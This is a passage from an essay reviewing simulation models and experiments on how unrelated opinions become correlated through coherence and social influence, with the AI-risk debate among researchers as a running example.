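Baumann and colleagues stress that very small overlaps can be enough to align opinions, and that opinions on more controversial topics are more likely to correlate. Both claims hold only partly in the simplified version of their model, in which agents interact only with people who share their opinions. With the interaction strength they use for their diagram of outcomes, everyone stays neutral on non-overlapping topics until controversy (α) reaches 1. Just above 1, a minute overlap does align opinions. But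 at an α of 1.2, the mixed combinations disappear only when the overlap exceeds about 0.09, and at an α of 3, only when it exceeds about 0.48. More controversy helps to break up a neutral consensus, but once that has happened, it makes each of the four combinations of opinions more stable, because people who hold a mixed combination also reinforce one another.

In a version with three topics, two did not overlap with each other, but each overlapped with the third. Opinions on all three became almost perfectly correlated. Baumann and colleagues suggest this could explain correlations between entirely unrelated topics, and recommend looking for a third topic that a survey has missed. But a person thinking alone could also have a reason to connect the two topics through the third, even though the two share no arguments. This indirect link resembles the one in the previous section, where two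 claims about AI rested on one hypothesis.

### Alignment from a random start

In Schweighofer and colleagues' model, agents start with random opinions between −1 and 1 on each issue, and the issues have no built-in connection. Whether opinions on different issues become aligned depends on how agents judge who is similar to them.

In one version, agents judged each other by the distance between their opinions, and two agents who were close enough both moved to the midpoint. Agents who tolerated large differences reached consensus near the centre, while less tolerant agents formed a large central cluster with a few small groups at the edges. Opinions on different issues were not correlated in either case.

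In another version, agents judged each other by direction, meaning whether they were on the same side. Suppose three people's opinions on two proposals are (0.1, 0.1), (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.1, −0.1). The first person is equally far from the other two, but the first and second favour both proposals while the third opposes both, so a rule based on direction treats the first two as having the same outlook and the third as their opposite. When agents turned only towards those whose direction was similar enough, without changing how strongly they felt, a population of 2,500 ended up along a single line, with one group at each end.

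This worked for two issues but failed for 28. With that many issues, two people with random opinions almost always agree on some and disagree on others, so the angle between their sets of opinions is close to 90 degrees, and within 11 degrees of it for about two-thirds of pairs. If agents are tolerant enough to listen to someone at that angle, nearly everyone listens to everyone and they all converge; otherwise hardly anyone listens to anyone and nothing changes.

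To get alignment on 28 issues, Schweighofer and colleagues had to add repulsion to their model. Agents who agreed on balance moved closer together, while those who disagreed on balance moved further apart, even on issues where they had agreed. Small accidental differences at the start then grew until one dimension accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in opinions. Without alignment, each of the 28 dimensions would account for about 4 per cent.

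The model's psychological justification for repulsion is that agreeing with an opponent is uncomfortable, just as disagreeing with a friend is. The cited evidence is mixed. In one experiment, partisan voters who learned that the other party's leaders backed a policy turned against it. Another study found no such reaction, though it tested only one issue. The issues in this model really are unrelated, but alignment across many of them depends on repulsion, which may not occur in reality. In the AI debate, repulsion would mean that a researcher who had always supported safety testing turns against it after noticing how often people with a high p(doom) recommend it.

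### Mistrust among people who look for evidence

In all these models, agents never learn whether their opinions are true. AI researchers, however, run experiments, and many would say they follow the results. Weatherall and O'Connor's model is closer to such a community because its agents want the truth and gather evidence about it.

Agents face two unrelated problems, each like a doctor's choice between two drugs. The familiar drug works half the time. The new one works slightly more often, but agents don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. Each agent starts with a random credence that the new drug is better. In each round, those who think it is better try it several times and report the results to everyone. Those who doubt it keep using the familiar drug, so they learn about the new one only from others' reports. If agents trusted every report completely, they would always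 end up agreeing, sometimes on the wrong answer.

Weatherall and O'Connor's agents do not trust every report completely. An agent's confidence that a reported result really happened is

1 − *d* × *m* × (1 − *P*),

or zero if this is negative. *P* is the probability the agent gave to such a result before hearing the report, and *m* is the general level of mistrust. The distance *d* between the agent and the person reporting covers their credences on both problems. Two people who agree about the drug in question are therefore still far apart if they disagree about the other one. When *d* equals 1/*m*, the report has no effect. Beyond that distance, the agent's credence moves in the opposite direction from the evidence. Weatherall and O'Connor also ran a version in which agents simply ignore such reports.

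Suppose the new drug works either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, and an agent thinks the probability that it is the better drug is 0.40. A colleague reports one success, which the agent had expected with a probability of 0.48. If the agent were certain that the report was true, it would raise the 0.40 to 0.50, and if it were certain that the drug had really failed, it would lower the 0.40 to 0.31. Let *m* be 1.5, and compare two colleagues who both put the probability that the drug is better at 0.60.

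| | Colleague who agrees about the other problem | Colleague whose credence there differs by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance *d* | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Confidence in the report | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Agent's new credence | 0.47 | 0.38 |

Suppose two colleagues who hold the same view of a drug report the same favorable result to an agent. If one of them disagrees with the agent on an unrelated matter, that colleague's report makes the agent more doubtful about the drug than before. As this happens repeatedly, each agent ends up listening to the same people on both problems, and their beliefs about the two change together.

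Weatherall and O'Connor ran the simulation 1,024 times for each combination of settings. When mistrust was low, agents usually agreed on the truth. As mistrust rose, they split on one problem and then on both, and their positions on the two problems correlated. Weatherall and O'Connor measured the correlation by its absolute size so that it would also count factions that were right about one problem and wrong about the other.

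This measure needs a baseline, because small groups show sizeable correlations by chance. If six people split three against three on two questions independently, the absolute correlation averages 0.40, and for 20 people split ten against ten it averages 0.17. Weatherall and O'Connor therefore ran comparison simulations in which trust on each problem depended only on agreement about that problem. Correlations were higher throughout their results when agents judged each other by both problems, though the difference was generally smaller with three problems. Very high mistrust weakened the correlation, because agents split into four camps, one for each combination of beliefs.

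High mistrust also left more agents with false beliefs. Only agents who believe in the better drug test it, so the agents who most need the results are the most likely to dismiss them.

In another set of simulations, half the agents began certain of the right answer to one problem and the other half began certain of the wrong one. Opinions on a new problem tended to divide along the same line, though which side ended up with which answer varied from run to run. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that the fixed belief could equally be a social identity, such as membership of a political party. A comparable case in AI would be if the safety and ethics communities, already in dispute, also split over a new question, such as whether some method of inspecting a model's internal workings is reliable. More contact between the two communities would not necessarily prevent this, since opinions in the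 simulations tended to divide even though all the agents heard one another's results.

The discounting rule is also defensible, so this account attributes less irrationality to people with bundled beliefs than most accounts do. If someone keeps reaching conclusions that seem false to you, you have some reason to doubt their other work. The agents use evidence about who believes what, which Hedden's definition of unrelated beliefs sets aside. Each agent therefore has a reason to change both beliefs, although neither belief supports the other. This is still social alignment by the definitions in the first section, because the agents' trust in particular people produces the pairing.

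The result depends on how agents combine agreement and disagreement. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest that if agents judged others by the belief they were closest on, each additional topic would give agents another chance to find common ground. This rule might reduce factions instead of creating them, but they did not simulate it. Their agents also report honestly from unbiased trials. Mistrust can be useful when some participants are trying to mislead, as a company with a product to sell might.

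The model also fits disputes that researchers can test repeatedly, such as whether a safety technique catches a certain kind of failure, better than it fits disputes about p(doom). Human extinction can't be tested this way, so estimates of p(doom) depend much more on judgements about whom to believe and on arguments, which the model does not represent.

### Learning which beliefs go together

Weatherall and O'Connor's agents could all communicate, but they trusted some agents more than others. In *Beyond Social Contagion* (2018), Amir Goldberg and Sarah Stein showed that groups with different bundles can emerge even without divided networks or existing groups. In their model, agents learn from one another which behaviours or beliefs seem compatible. An agent that sees another display two behaviours together comes to associate them, and then adjusts its own preferences to fit the associations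 it has learned.

A newcomer to an online forum about AI might learn in this way that people who expect AGI soon also tend to admire prediction markets. The newcomer may accept or reject both views, but now sees them as belonging together, and holding one without the other begins to feel odd. This resembles Converse's account of people receiving ideas as a package, except that nobody has to design the package. Goldberg and Stein's model depends on each agent's wish for consistency, so it partly belongs with the models that combine coherence with social influence.

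### What a simulation can establish

Weatherall and O'Connor describe their work as "how possibly" modelling, which looks for minimal conditions under which a phenomenon could arise. Simulations are good at this. A single set of rules that produces strongly correlated beliefs without a shared underlying cause is enough to refute the argument that such beliefs must have one. Simulations can also show which assumptions a particular model needs. In Baumann and colleagues' model, opinions split into opposing camps only if people prefer contact with others like themselves, and in Schweighofer and colleagues' model, opinions on 28 issues do not align without repulsion.

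But an assumption that one model needs may be unnecessary in another. Different bundles formed in Goldberg and Stein's model without segregated contacts, and factions formed in Weatherall and O'Connor's even when agents ignored colleagues with distant beliefs rather than being repelled by them. Social influence could therefore align AI researchers' beliefs even if they talk freely across camps, and evidence that their networks are segregated would not confirm any of these models.

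Survey data provide only a weak check on the model by Baumann and colleagues. They compared its outcomes with answers to 67 questions from the 2016 American National Election Studies survey, which had 4,270 respondents, and found pairs of questions resembling each outcome. For example, opinions on the 2010 health care law were divided but had almost no correlation (0.03) with opinions on whether voting is a duty. Opinions on which bathrooms transgender people should use and on a wall along the Mexican border had a correlation of 0.44. Baumann and colleagues call these two topics rather unrelated, but a general attitude to tradition or to outsiders could connect them. The correlation is also far below the near-perfect one in their simulation. They acknowledge that the survey cannot test the role of social contact, because it does not record who talks to whom or how opinions change over time.

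The first of the four tests, which compares separate communities, is a better check. Researchers can rerun a simulation many times to see whether a pairing reverses, as it could for Ann and her friends. The AI debate has happened only once, so they cannot tell from its history which pairings might have come out differently. Experiments that assign participants to separate "worlds" come closer to rerunning a simulation, because each world starts afresh with real people.

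## Models that combine coherence and social influence

In Goldberg and Stein's model, agents seek consistent beliefs and learn from one another, but the model does not weigh coherence against social influence. Other researchers give the two separate strengths, so they can weaken either one and see whether the bundles remain.

### One term for coherence and one for conformity

*Collective Dynamics of Belief Evolution under Cognitive Coherence and Social Conformity* (Rodriguez, Bollen and Ahn, 2015) models a belief as a link between two concepts. The link is positive if the person thinks the concepts go together and negative if not. Three beliefs that connect three concepts in a triangle are coherent if the product of their signs is positive.

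Suppose someone admires an AI company, knows that it is building increasingly powerful AI, and thinks that building such AI is wrong. Two of these links are positive and one is negative, so the triangle is incoherent. The person can restore coherence by turning against the company, deciding that it isn't really building such AI, or deciding that building it is acceptable. The rule does not favour changes that make the person's beliefs more accurate. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that coherence in this sense need not match logical consistency.

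Each agent tries to keep a quantity called energy low:

energy = *J* × incoherence + *I* × disagreement with contacts

Incoherence runs from −1, when every triangle is coherent, to +1, when none is. *J* is the weight of coherence and *I* is the weight of peer influence. At each step, one agent passes a randomly chosen belief to a contact. The contact adopts it if doing so lowers their energy. If it would raise their energy by Δ, they still adopt it with probability e^(−Δ/*T*), where *T* is their susceptibility to influence.

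Each simulated agent had five concepts, which gives ten beliefs (one per pair of concepts) and ten triangles (one per set of three). If an agent's beliefs are fully coherent and all its contacts disagree with one of them, changing that belief to match theirs makes three triangles incoherent. Incoherence then rises from −1 to −0.4, which adds 0.6*J* to the agent's energy. Agreeing with all its contacts on that one belief subtracts at most 0.2*I*. The agent therefore gives in without resistance only if *I* is more than three times *J*.

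Full conversion is harder still, because the nearest fully coherent alternative differs in four beliefs. If the agent changes them one at a time, incoherence rises from −1 to −0.4 and then −0.2, before falling to −0.4 and back to −1. Until the agent has changed all four, any of its old friends can pull it back.

Rodriguez and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents with five contacts each on average. When peer influence was much stronger than coherence, the population could reach consensus. When the two were about equally strong, two or more large belief systems often coexisted, even after hundreds of billions of steps.

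They also placed a small community with its own coherent beliefs beside a large mainstream one. If peer influence dominated, whether the minority kept its beliefs depended on how many of its contacts were outsiders. If coherence had enough weight, the minority kept its beliefs even when its members mixed completely with everyone else. Coherent beliefs also spread more easily. The number of unwavering agents needed to convert a whole population was about half as large if their beliefs were coherent.

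Consensus could also be unstable when the shared beliefs were incoherent. In one simulation, Rodriguez and colleagues started all agents with the same incoherent beliefs and gave 1 per cent of them random ones. The consensus collapsed, and the population later settled on a different, more coherent set. All these results come from simulated agents, and Rodriguez and colleagues did not compare them with data on real groups.

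### Coherent people whose beliefs do not correlate

The triangle rule has a consequence that matters for surveys. There are four coherent combinations of views about the AI company:

| The company is | It is building powerful AI | Building powerful AI is |
|---|---|---|
| good | yes | right |
| good | no | wrong |
| bad | yes | wrong |
| bad | no | right |

Suppose people who never talk to each other settle on these four combinations of answers in equal numbers. Any two of a person's answers determine the third, but no pair of answers correlates across the population. Half of the people who admire the company think it is building powerful AI, and so do half of those who dislike it. Someone who compared survey answers only in pairs would find no bundle, even though everyone's beliefs are perfectly coherent.

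Now suppose that people talk until only two combinations remain. If the first and fourth remain, everyone approves of building powerful AI, and the company's admirers think it is doing so while its critics think it isn't. If the second and third remain, everyone disapproves, and the critics think the company is building it while the admirers think it isn't. The first two answers are perfectly correlated in both cases, but with opposite signs. In this model, coherence limits which combinations people can comfortably hold, and social influence reduces them to the few that produce a correlation.

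### How many conversations it takes to change someone's mind

In a later version, Aiyappa, Flammini and Ahn (2024), in *Emergence of simple and complex contagion dynamics from weighted belief networks*, let beliefs vary in strength between −1 and 1. For a person with three linked beliefs, hearing someone express one of them changes it as follows:

new belief = old belief + α × speaker's belief + β × (product of the other two beliefs)

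Here α is the strength of social influence and β is the strength of coherence. The model limits results to the range from −1 to 1. In their main simulations, Aiyappa and colleagues set α to 1.5 and β to 1, and added random noise.

Suppose there is no noise and someone holds the incoherent beliefs −1, +1 and +1. If a contact expresses +1 on the first belief, that belief becomes −1 + 1.5 + 1 = 1.5, which the model cuts to 1, so one conversation makes this person coherent. If someone who already holds +1, +1 and +1 hears −1 on the first belief, that belief falls only to 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5. It takes three such messages in a row to make the belief negative, and a single message from a friend who agrees restores it to +1. If β were zero, the first opposing message would make the belief negative, so the resistance comes entirely from coherence.

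Aiyappa and colleagues simulated a person whose 39 contacts never changed their views. When the person's beliefs were incoherent, even a few contacts with a coherent set gave a good chance of conversion, and each additional contact added less. When the person already held a coherent set, the chance of switching to a rival set stayed low until many contacts held it, then rose sharply. Conversion from incoherent beliefs spread best through random networks, while switching between coherent sets spread best through networks in which a person's friends know one another, because the friends reinforce the same message.

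If this is right, a student with no settled view of AI could adopt a whole bundle of beliefs from one persuasive acquaintance, while an established researcher would switch to another bundle only after hearing from many colleagues. Researchers could test this by recording whom people had talked to before they changed their minds.

### Arguments that bear on two questions

In these models, beliefs are coherent when their signs match. In *An Argument Communication Model of Polarization and Ideological Alignment* (Banisch and Olbrich, 2018), beliefs rest on arguments, each of which an agent either accepts or doesn't. An agent's opinion on an issue is the number of accepted arguments in favour minus the number against. Two agents are paired at random, and if their opinions are close enough, one adopts the other's view of a single argument.

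Some arguments bear on two issues. For example, some arguments for subsidising coal are also arguments against subsidising renewable energy, and vice versa. In one set-up, each issue had three arguments for and three against, and four of the six also counted the opposite way on the other issue. Even if people accept arguments at random, their opinions on the two issues have a correlation of −0.67 before any discussion. Someone who favours the first issue as strongly as possible must be at least mildly opposed to the second.

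Conversation strengthens this correlation. When 1,000 agents listened only to those within one point of them on the first issue (on a scale from −3 to 3), they split into two camps on that issue and took opposite sides on the second as well. When they listened to agents up to three points away, they drifted towards a moderate consensus. When they instead compared opinions on both issues and listened only to agents who differed slightly from them, they formed several groups and left the centre empty, and some mixed combinations of opinions survived.

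Argument exchange therefore combines the two explanations. Each agent's two opinions are linked within the mind because the arguments they accept bear on both. Which arguments they accept depends on whom they have listened to, which is social alignment. Refuting an argument that bears on both opinions would move both, as linkage predicts, and the opinions would also follow the agent's conversations, as social alignment predicts.

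The process also bundles unrelated arguments. In an example about energy, Banisch and Olbrich used five statements that each counted for or against nuclear power, coal and renewables. One simulation of 1,000 agents ended with 471 favouring renewables, 359 favouring nuclear power and 170 favouring coal. Only the nuclear group accepted that wind and solar farms spoil the landscape, and everyone in it also accepted that growing economies need reliable, scalable energy. The correlation between these two beliefs across all agents was 0.71. Neither belief is evidence for the other, but both count against renewables or for their rivals, so agents who favoured nuclear power kept passing them to each other. In the AI debate, beliefs about how chips work and how governments behave could become correlated in the same way if both served as arguments for a slowdown.

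Banisch and Olbrich's model leaves out group identity and any tendency to judge arguments by whether they suit one's existing views. Its agents also all agree on which positions each argument supports or opposes, so it does not cover disputes about what a fact implies.

### Linked questions and the same evidence

*Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs* (Freeborn, 2024) leaves out social influence altogether. In its model, all agents see the same evidence and agree on how the questions bear on each other. They differ only in their initial credences.

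In one example, a barometer reads "low", and agents have credences about whether air pressure is low and whether the barometer is reliable. They agree that a reliable barometer is right 90 per cent of the time and an unreliable one is wrong 90 per cent of the time. The table shows the results of applying Bayes' rule to four agents whose initial credences in the two claims are uncorrelated.

| | Pressure is low: before | Barometer is reliable: before | Pressure is low: after | Barometer is reliable: after |
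|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Person 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Person 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Person 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

A single reading that all four accept raises the correlation between the two beliefs from 0 to 0.96. Persons 1 and 4 also end up further apart than they began. The two beliefs could instead be about whether AI is dangerous, in place of the pressure, and whether the people who warn about it are reliable, in place of the barometer. The same warning would then make some people more worried and others less, and their views of the danger would become correlated with their views of the people who gave it.

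In Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations, mistrust made people's answers to two unrelated problems correlate, but which answers went together varied by chance. In Freeborn's model, the agreed links between the questions determine which beliefs go together, so the same pairing should recur wherever people agree on those links and see similar evidence. More complex links can produce more than two factions, and an example with five linked hypotheses produced four.

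Freeborn also argues that rational agents in this model should never expect their beliefs to spread out in all directions. If their beliefs diverge overall, they should also expect those beliefs to become more correlated. This result requires the agents to agree on how the questions are related, but people in the AI debate often disagree about this, for example about how takeoff relates to timelines. The factions also depend on incomplete evidence, because the agents would converge if they had enough evidence to settle every question separately.

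The LessWrong post *polarization is not standard bayesian* raises a difficulty for such rational accounts. People's beliefs often move in predictable ways as they sort into ideological camps, whereas a Bayesian cannot expect their own credence to move in a particular direction. Person 1 in the table illustrates the rule. Before looking, they expect a "low" reading with probability 0.56, which would raise their credence that pressure is low to 0.82, and a "high" reading with probability 0.44, which would lower it to 0.55. The average is 0.70, their starting credence. Someone who joins an AI safety group expecting to become more worried breaks this rule, unless that expectation changes their credence now. Foreseeable drift is therefore a sign that something other than the evidence is moving people's beliefs, which could be social influence but also habit or mood.

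### A combined model and survey data

Di Ciocco, Pérez-Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Ideological polarization in static networks*, tried to locate real opinions within a model that combines coherence and social influence. They started from Baumann and colleagues' equations, in which topics can overlap, but gave each agent a fixed set of contacts. Homophily determined how much weight agents gave to like-minded contacts.

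When influence was strong and homophily low, agents mostly reached consensus. Above a homophily of about 1, they split into four camps or two, depending on the overlap, as in Baumann and colleagues' simulations. With stronger homophily, the four camps persisted at higher levels of overlap because people in different camps influenced one another less. Opinions were milder with four camps than in a population split on only one topic, because people who disagreed about the first topic found each other more persuasive if they agreed about the second. This moderating effect disappeared once overlap had eliminated the mixed combinations of opinions.

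Di Ciocco and colleagues then took 11 questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies survey. For each of the 55 possible pairs, they looked for the levels of homophily and overlap at which their simulations best matched the spread of answers. Pairs on which respondents were divided over both questions fell into two regions, one with high homophily and low overlap and the other with low homophily and high overlap. This suggests that either strong social sorting or strong links between topics can divide a population on two questions.

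This fit does little to show which process operated. Without data on respondents' contacts, the researchers had to infer homophily from the opinions it was meant to explain. The homophily estimate also varied widely from one pair of questions to another, even though the same people answered all 11. The comparison left out respondents who took no position, who were a significant share on some topics.

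### Telling the routes apart

Very different settings can therefore produce two camps with opposing bundles. They differ in what would bring the camps together.

| What keeps the camps apart | What would bring them together |
|---|---|
| Both sets of beliefs are coherent, and coherence has a large weight (Rodriguez and colleagues) | Pressure from many contacts at once, or events that make one set incoherent |
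| Coherence has less weight, but the camps have few contacts (same model) | More contact |
| People accept arguments only from those with similar opinions (Banisch and Olbrich) | Listening to people with more distant opinions |
| People interpret the same evidence through different background beliefs (Freeborn) | Evidence that settles the background questions |

Contact is the easiest of these to observe. Most collaborations in AI safety and AI ethics stay within one community, so the present division fits the first two rows. Studying researchers who work across the divide for several years would be more informative. If they kept their original bundles, that would count against isolation as the main cause, though their views may already have been unusually firm.

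The size of a bundle may also be evidence of how it formed. *Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026) reviews a simulation by Medo and colleagues in which one person accepts a few claims and infers the rest from which claims seem to go together. Even a few mistaken connections made the resulting beliefs much less consistent, and the problem grew with the number of claims. If people reason in this simple way, a large, consistent bundle is hard to build alone. People who examine more of the claims independently do better, but that takes time.

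Vaccario and colleagues also describe researchers who use repeated surveys to infer the links between a person's beliefs and predict how those beliefs will change. This gives more direct evidence about real minds than a simulation does, but respondents also talk to their friends between surveys, which could change their beliefs too. They call for models that combine coherence and social influence more fully, and for experiments that can separate their effects.

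## Experiments on group cues and on changing one belief at a time

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) ran the same debate in ten separate "worlds" to see whether the same opinions would go together each time. Across two studies, 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans took part. Macy also co-wrote the latte study, and this experiment tests on real people the idea that small early differences can grow into divisions between groups.

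### Ten versions of one debate

Participants gave their opinions on up to 20 statements about subjects such as robot lawyers, licensed jurors and a ban on cryptocurrencies. The researchers had pretested the statements to find ones on which people had few settled opinions and the parties barely differed. They randomly assigned participants to ten worlds of equal size, each with about 227 people in the first study. Participants did not know that other worlds existed.

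In eight of the worlds, the color of each statement showed participants which party had so far been more likely to agree with it, with blue for Democrats, red for Republicans, and purple if the parties were level. Each participant then agreed or disagreed, and the colors shown to the next person in that world took that answer into account. In the other two worlds every statement was purple, so people answered without a group cue.

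In the first study, the cue raised the share of answers that matched the majority of earlier participants from the same party, from 51 to 62 per cent. It also widened the average gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who agreed with a statement, from about 0.10 to 0.29 among people who identified strongly with their party and from 0.08 to 0.21 among the rest.

The party that leaned towards a statement changed between worlds on 13 of the 20 issues. In one world, a Democratic majority backed a statement about student character, while in four others a Republican majority backed it and Democrats opposed it. Between any two worlds with cues, the leaning party differed 49 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce. If the parties had differed because a statement appealed more to one side's values, the same party should have leaned towards it in every world.

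The correlations between issues were just as erratic across worlds. In one world, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely to think life will be better in 100 years (a correlation of −0.23), but in another they were more likely to think so (0.20). Across all 190 pairs of issues, the correlations in one world explained on average only 3 per cent of the variance in the correlations in another.

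Some of this variation is sampling noise. With 227 people, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.07, so correlations would differ somewhat even between identical worlds. But the two cryptocurrency figures are 0.43 apart, which is more than four times the standard error of the difference between two such correlations. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, even among the 5,320 comparisons the data allow.

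The bundles that formed were loose, however. If half the population agrees with each of two statements and only party connects them, the correlation between the statements is the product of their party gaps. Gaps of 0.6, as in the first section's example, give a correlation of 0.36, but gaps of 0.25, which are typical of the worlds with cues, give only 0.06. A coloured font is a mild form of influence, and Macy and colleagues expect that a chat room, where people could put pressure on one another, would have produced much stronger effects.

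Which party came to favor each statement depended heavily on who answered first. The party gap among the first ten respondents correlated at 0.67 with the gap among later respondents. The gap in the worlds without cues, which reflects how much a statement appeals to each party on its merits, predicted the later gap less well. The article reports two different values for that correlation, both well below 0.67.

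Macy and colleagues showed participants only which party was ahead, not by how much, which made it easier for early answers to settle the outcome. In an earlier experiment with music downloads, different songs became hits in different worlds, but a later reanalysis found that the worlds were drifting back towards the ranking that listeners produced without influence, because each download of an unpopular song nudged it up the chart for everyone after. Macy and colleagues wanted to prevent this drift, and with only the leader shown, one stray answer could rarely reverse an established lead. *The marginal majority effect*, which reuses their data, points out that a bare lead therefore had the same effect as a huge one. Macy and colleagues argue that their design is realistic, because people usually know which party backs a policy better than they know the numbers. They found no sign that the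 worlds were converging by the end, but could not rule out that they eventually would have.

The survey also asked participants for each opinion "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican". Some may have given the position they thought a loyal party member should take instead of their own, so the results may overstate how much the cue changed their minds.

The experiment is a direct form of the separate-communities test, and its result fits social alignment. But the statements had little to do with one another, so linkage did not predict stable correlations between them. The experiment shows that a group cue is enough to tie unrelated opinions together, in a direction that depends on chance, but not that a cue could reverse the connection between, for example, expecting AI to have its own goals and doubting that anyone could switch it off. Testing this would require putting pairs of linked statements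 into the same worlds as the unlinked ones.

### When people think about the content

The second study, with 2,310 participants, used the same statements and cues but presented them as a game. Players competed for a $100 prize by predicting which party was more likely to agree with each statement, and their predictions were scored against a separate survey. Before predicting, players who saw cues had to choose ideology, history or popularity as the explanation for the party lean they had been shown. Players gave their own opinions last.

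The game weakened the cue's influence, although Macy and colleagues had expected the opposite. Players contradicted the cue in 38 per cent of their predictions, and their opinions then followed their predictions. The party gaps in worlds without cues now correlated at 0.69 with the gaps in worlds with them, while the answers of the first ten people correlated at only 0.42 with later answers. The intrinsic appeal of the statements explained about 48 per cent of the variance. The early answers explained 18 per cent, down from 45 per cent in the first study.

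The researchers suggest that having to explain a party's position drew attention away from the crowd and towards the content of the statement. They proposed this after seeing the results, and the game differed from the survey in other ways, including the prize and the extra steps between seeing the cue and giving an opinion. If they are right, the relative influence of the group and of a person's own reasoning depends partly on what people are doing when they form a view. Someone who writes out the case for a claim about AI will probably rely less on the group than someone who scrolls past it in a feed. Even in the game, social influence was strong enough to divide the parties, and which party took which side varied between worlds.

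Another experiment, reported in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, tested the influence of a single person instead of a party. About 950 people chose a political candidate based on trivial characteristics, and the candidate then revealed a randomly assigned opinion on a controversial question. Median agreement with the right-wing view was 56 among people whose candidate held it and 39 among those whose candidate held the left-wing view. The effect was modest. A randomly chosen person from the first group would agree more than one from the second about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the candidate made no difference. Among Democrats alone, the shift was small enough that it could have been chance.

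This comes close to the test of personal ties, because the choice of candidate came before the opinion and a random draw determined what the opinion was. The article attributes the shift to a desire for coherence, since people who have picked a candidate want the choice to make sense. On this account, social influence can work through a motive within each mind, because the desire for coherence leads people to take their opinions from someone else.

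### Changing one opinion and watching the others

Coppock and Green ran the second of the four tests on political opinions, looking for what Converse called dynamic constraint. The method is to give a random part of the sample information that bears on one opinion but not directly on another. If both opinions change, the change may have spread from the first to the second through a broader belief, although the information could also have affected both directly. If only the first changes, no broader belief has passed the change on to the second.

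In their largest study, participants read one of four newspaper opinion articles, or none, and then answered 16 questions, four on each article's topic. The articles argued for funding transport through user fees instead of subsidies, for a flat tax, against government-run health care for veterans, and for deregulating banks. All four criticised government as wasteful or meddling, so a reader persuaded by one had an obvious reason to become more sceptical of government on the other three topics.

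Coppock and Green ran the study on two online panels, MTurk and Lucid, and on an "elite" sample of Capitol Hill staff, journalists, political professionals and people who work in finance. In the elite sample, 97 per cent read the news at least once a day.

| | MTurk | Lucid | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,001 | 2,524 | 2,181 |
| Average correlation between answers on the same topic | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
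| Average correlation between answers on different topics | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Effect of an article on its own topic (standard deviations) | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Effect on the other topics (standard deviations) | 0.004 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Effect on other topics as a share of the direct effect | 0.8% | −9.4% | 6.4% |
| 95% confidence interval for that share | −8% to 9% | −24% to 5% | −26% to 26% |

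The articles persuaded people on the topics they covered but almost never on other topics. Across the three samples combined, the effect on other topics was 1.4 per cent of the direct effect, with a confidence interval from −8 to 6 per cent. Nine of the 144 individual effects on other topics were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about seven.

If two opinions are correlated only because one acts on the other, moving the first by one standard deviation should move the second by roughly their correlation, measured in standard deviations. The expected carry-over would then be 22 per cent of the direct effect in the elite sample, which lies inside the confidence interval, 6 per cent on MTurk and zero on Lucid. The online panels therefore had almost no bundle across these topics to explain, while the elite sample had one but was too small to show whether linkage produced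 it. The study is strong evidence against large carry-over among ordinary Americans and much weaker evidence about elites.

A second study used opinions that correlate more strongly, at 0.3 to 0.7. Some participants read that employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. Others read the same statement about employers "who have deeply held religious convictions". The extra words raised agreement by more than 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, both in the original study and in a replication with about 2,950 people. They had no consistent effect on opinions about same-sex marriage or prayer in schools. Coppock and Green conclude that people who weigh religious conviction in one domain don't carry it over to another. But the two versions ask about different employers, so a participant could find religious objections a better excuse than plain prejudice without changing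 any belief that should affect their other opinions.

A third study reused a design by Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White in which people saw a graph of income inequality in the United States with either a full vertical scale, which made the rise look small, or a narrow one, which made it look steep. The steep graph raised the share who believed inequality had increased by 26 percentage points in the original and 23 in the replication. Approval of the economic system fell by 0.18 standard deviations in the original and 0.07 in the replication. Neither fall is significant alone, and Coppock and Green treat both as close to zero, but both are in the direction linkage predicts. Averaging them, weighted by precision, gives a fall of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.056, just short of conventional significance. The graph moved the belief about inequality by about half a standard deviation, so the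 carry-over to approval would be about a fifth, a small and uncertain effect.

Coppock and Green themselves raise another difficulty. The people whom an article persuades may be those whose opinions are least connected, because people with tightly connected beliefs resist the first change. The experiment would then miss the people it was designed to detect. In the models in the previous section, too, coherent agents' beliefs are the hardest to change.

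Most of the earlier experiments Coppock and Green review also found that changing one opinion did not change others. In one of the exceptions, a campaign of doorstep conversations about transgender rights also changed opinions about gay rights. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt, in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, mapped how attitudes connect and used the map to predict which ones would move after one of them changed. They tested these predictions in two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each. Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, counts this study among the evidence that dynamic constraint, the tendency for a change in one belief to change others, is weak in both the public and elites. He adds that many researchers who look for it and fail to find it never publish, which would make the published evidence for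 it look too strong.

The effects may be hard to find partly because experimenters look in the wrong places. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, Brandt discussed his finding that beliefs that go together across society are not necessarily connected in the same way within individuals. People who support abortion rights also tend to oppose the death penalty, but for a given person neither view has to depend on the other. The connections within individuals better predicted how their opinions would change. A survey of AI researchers has the same limitation, because a strong correlation between two beliefs across the sample doesn't show which belief to change to shift the other.

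### Why the well-informed still line up

In the elite sample, members' opinions correlated across topics, yet an argument that changed one opinion changed the others very little, if at all. Coppock and Green suspected that other people enforce this consistency, and added a small experiment to see whether that was possible.

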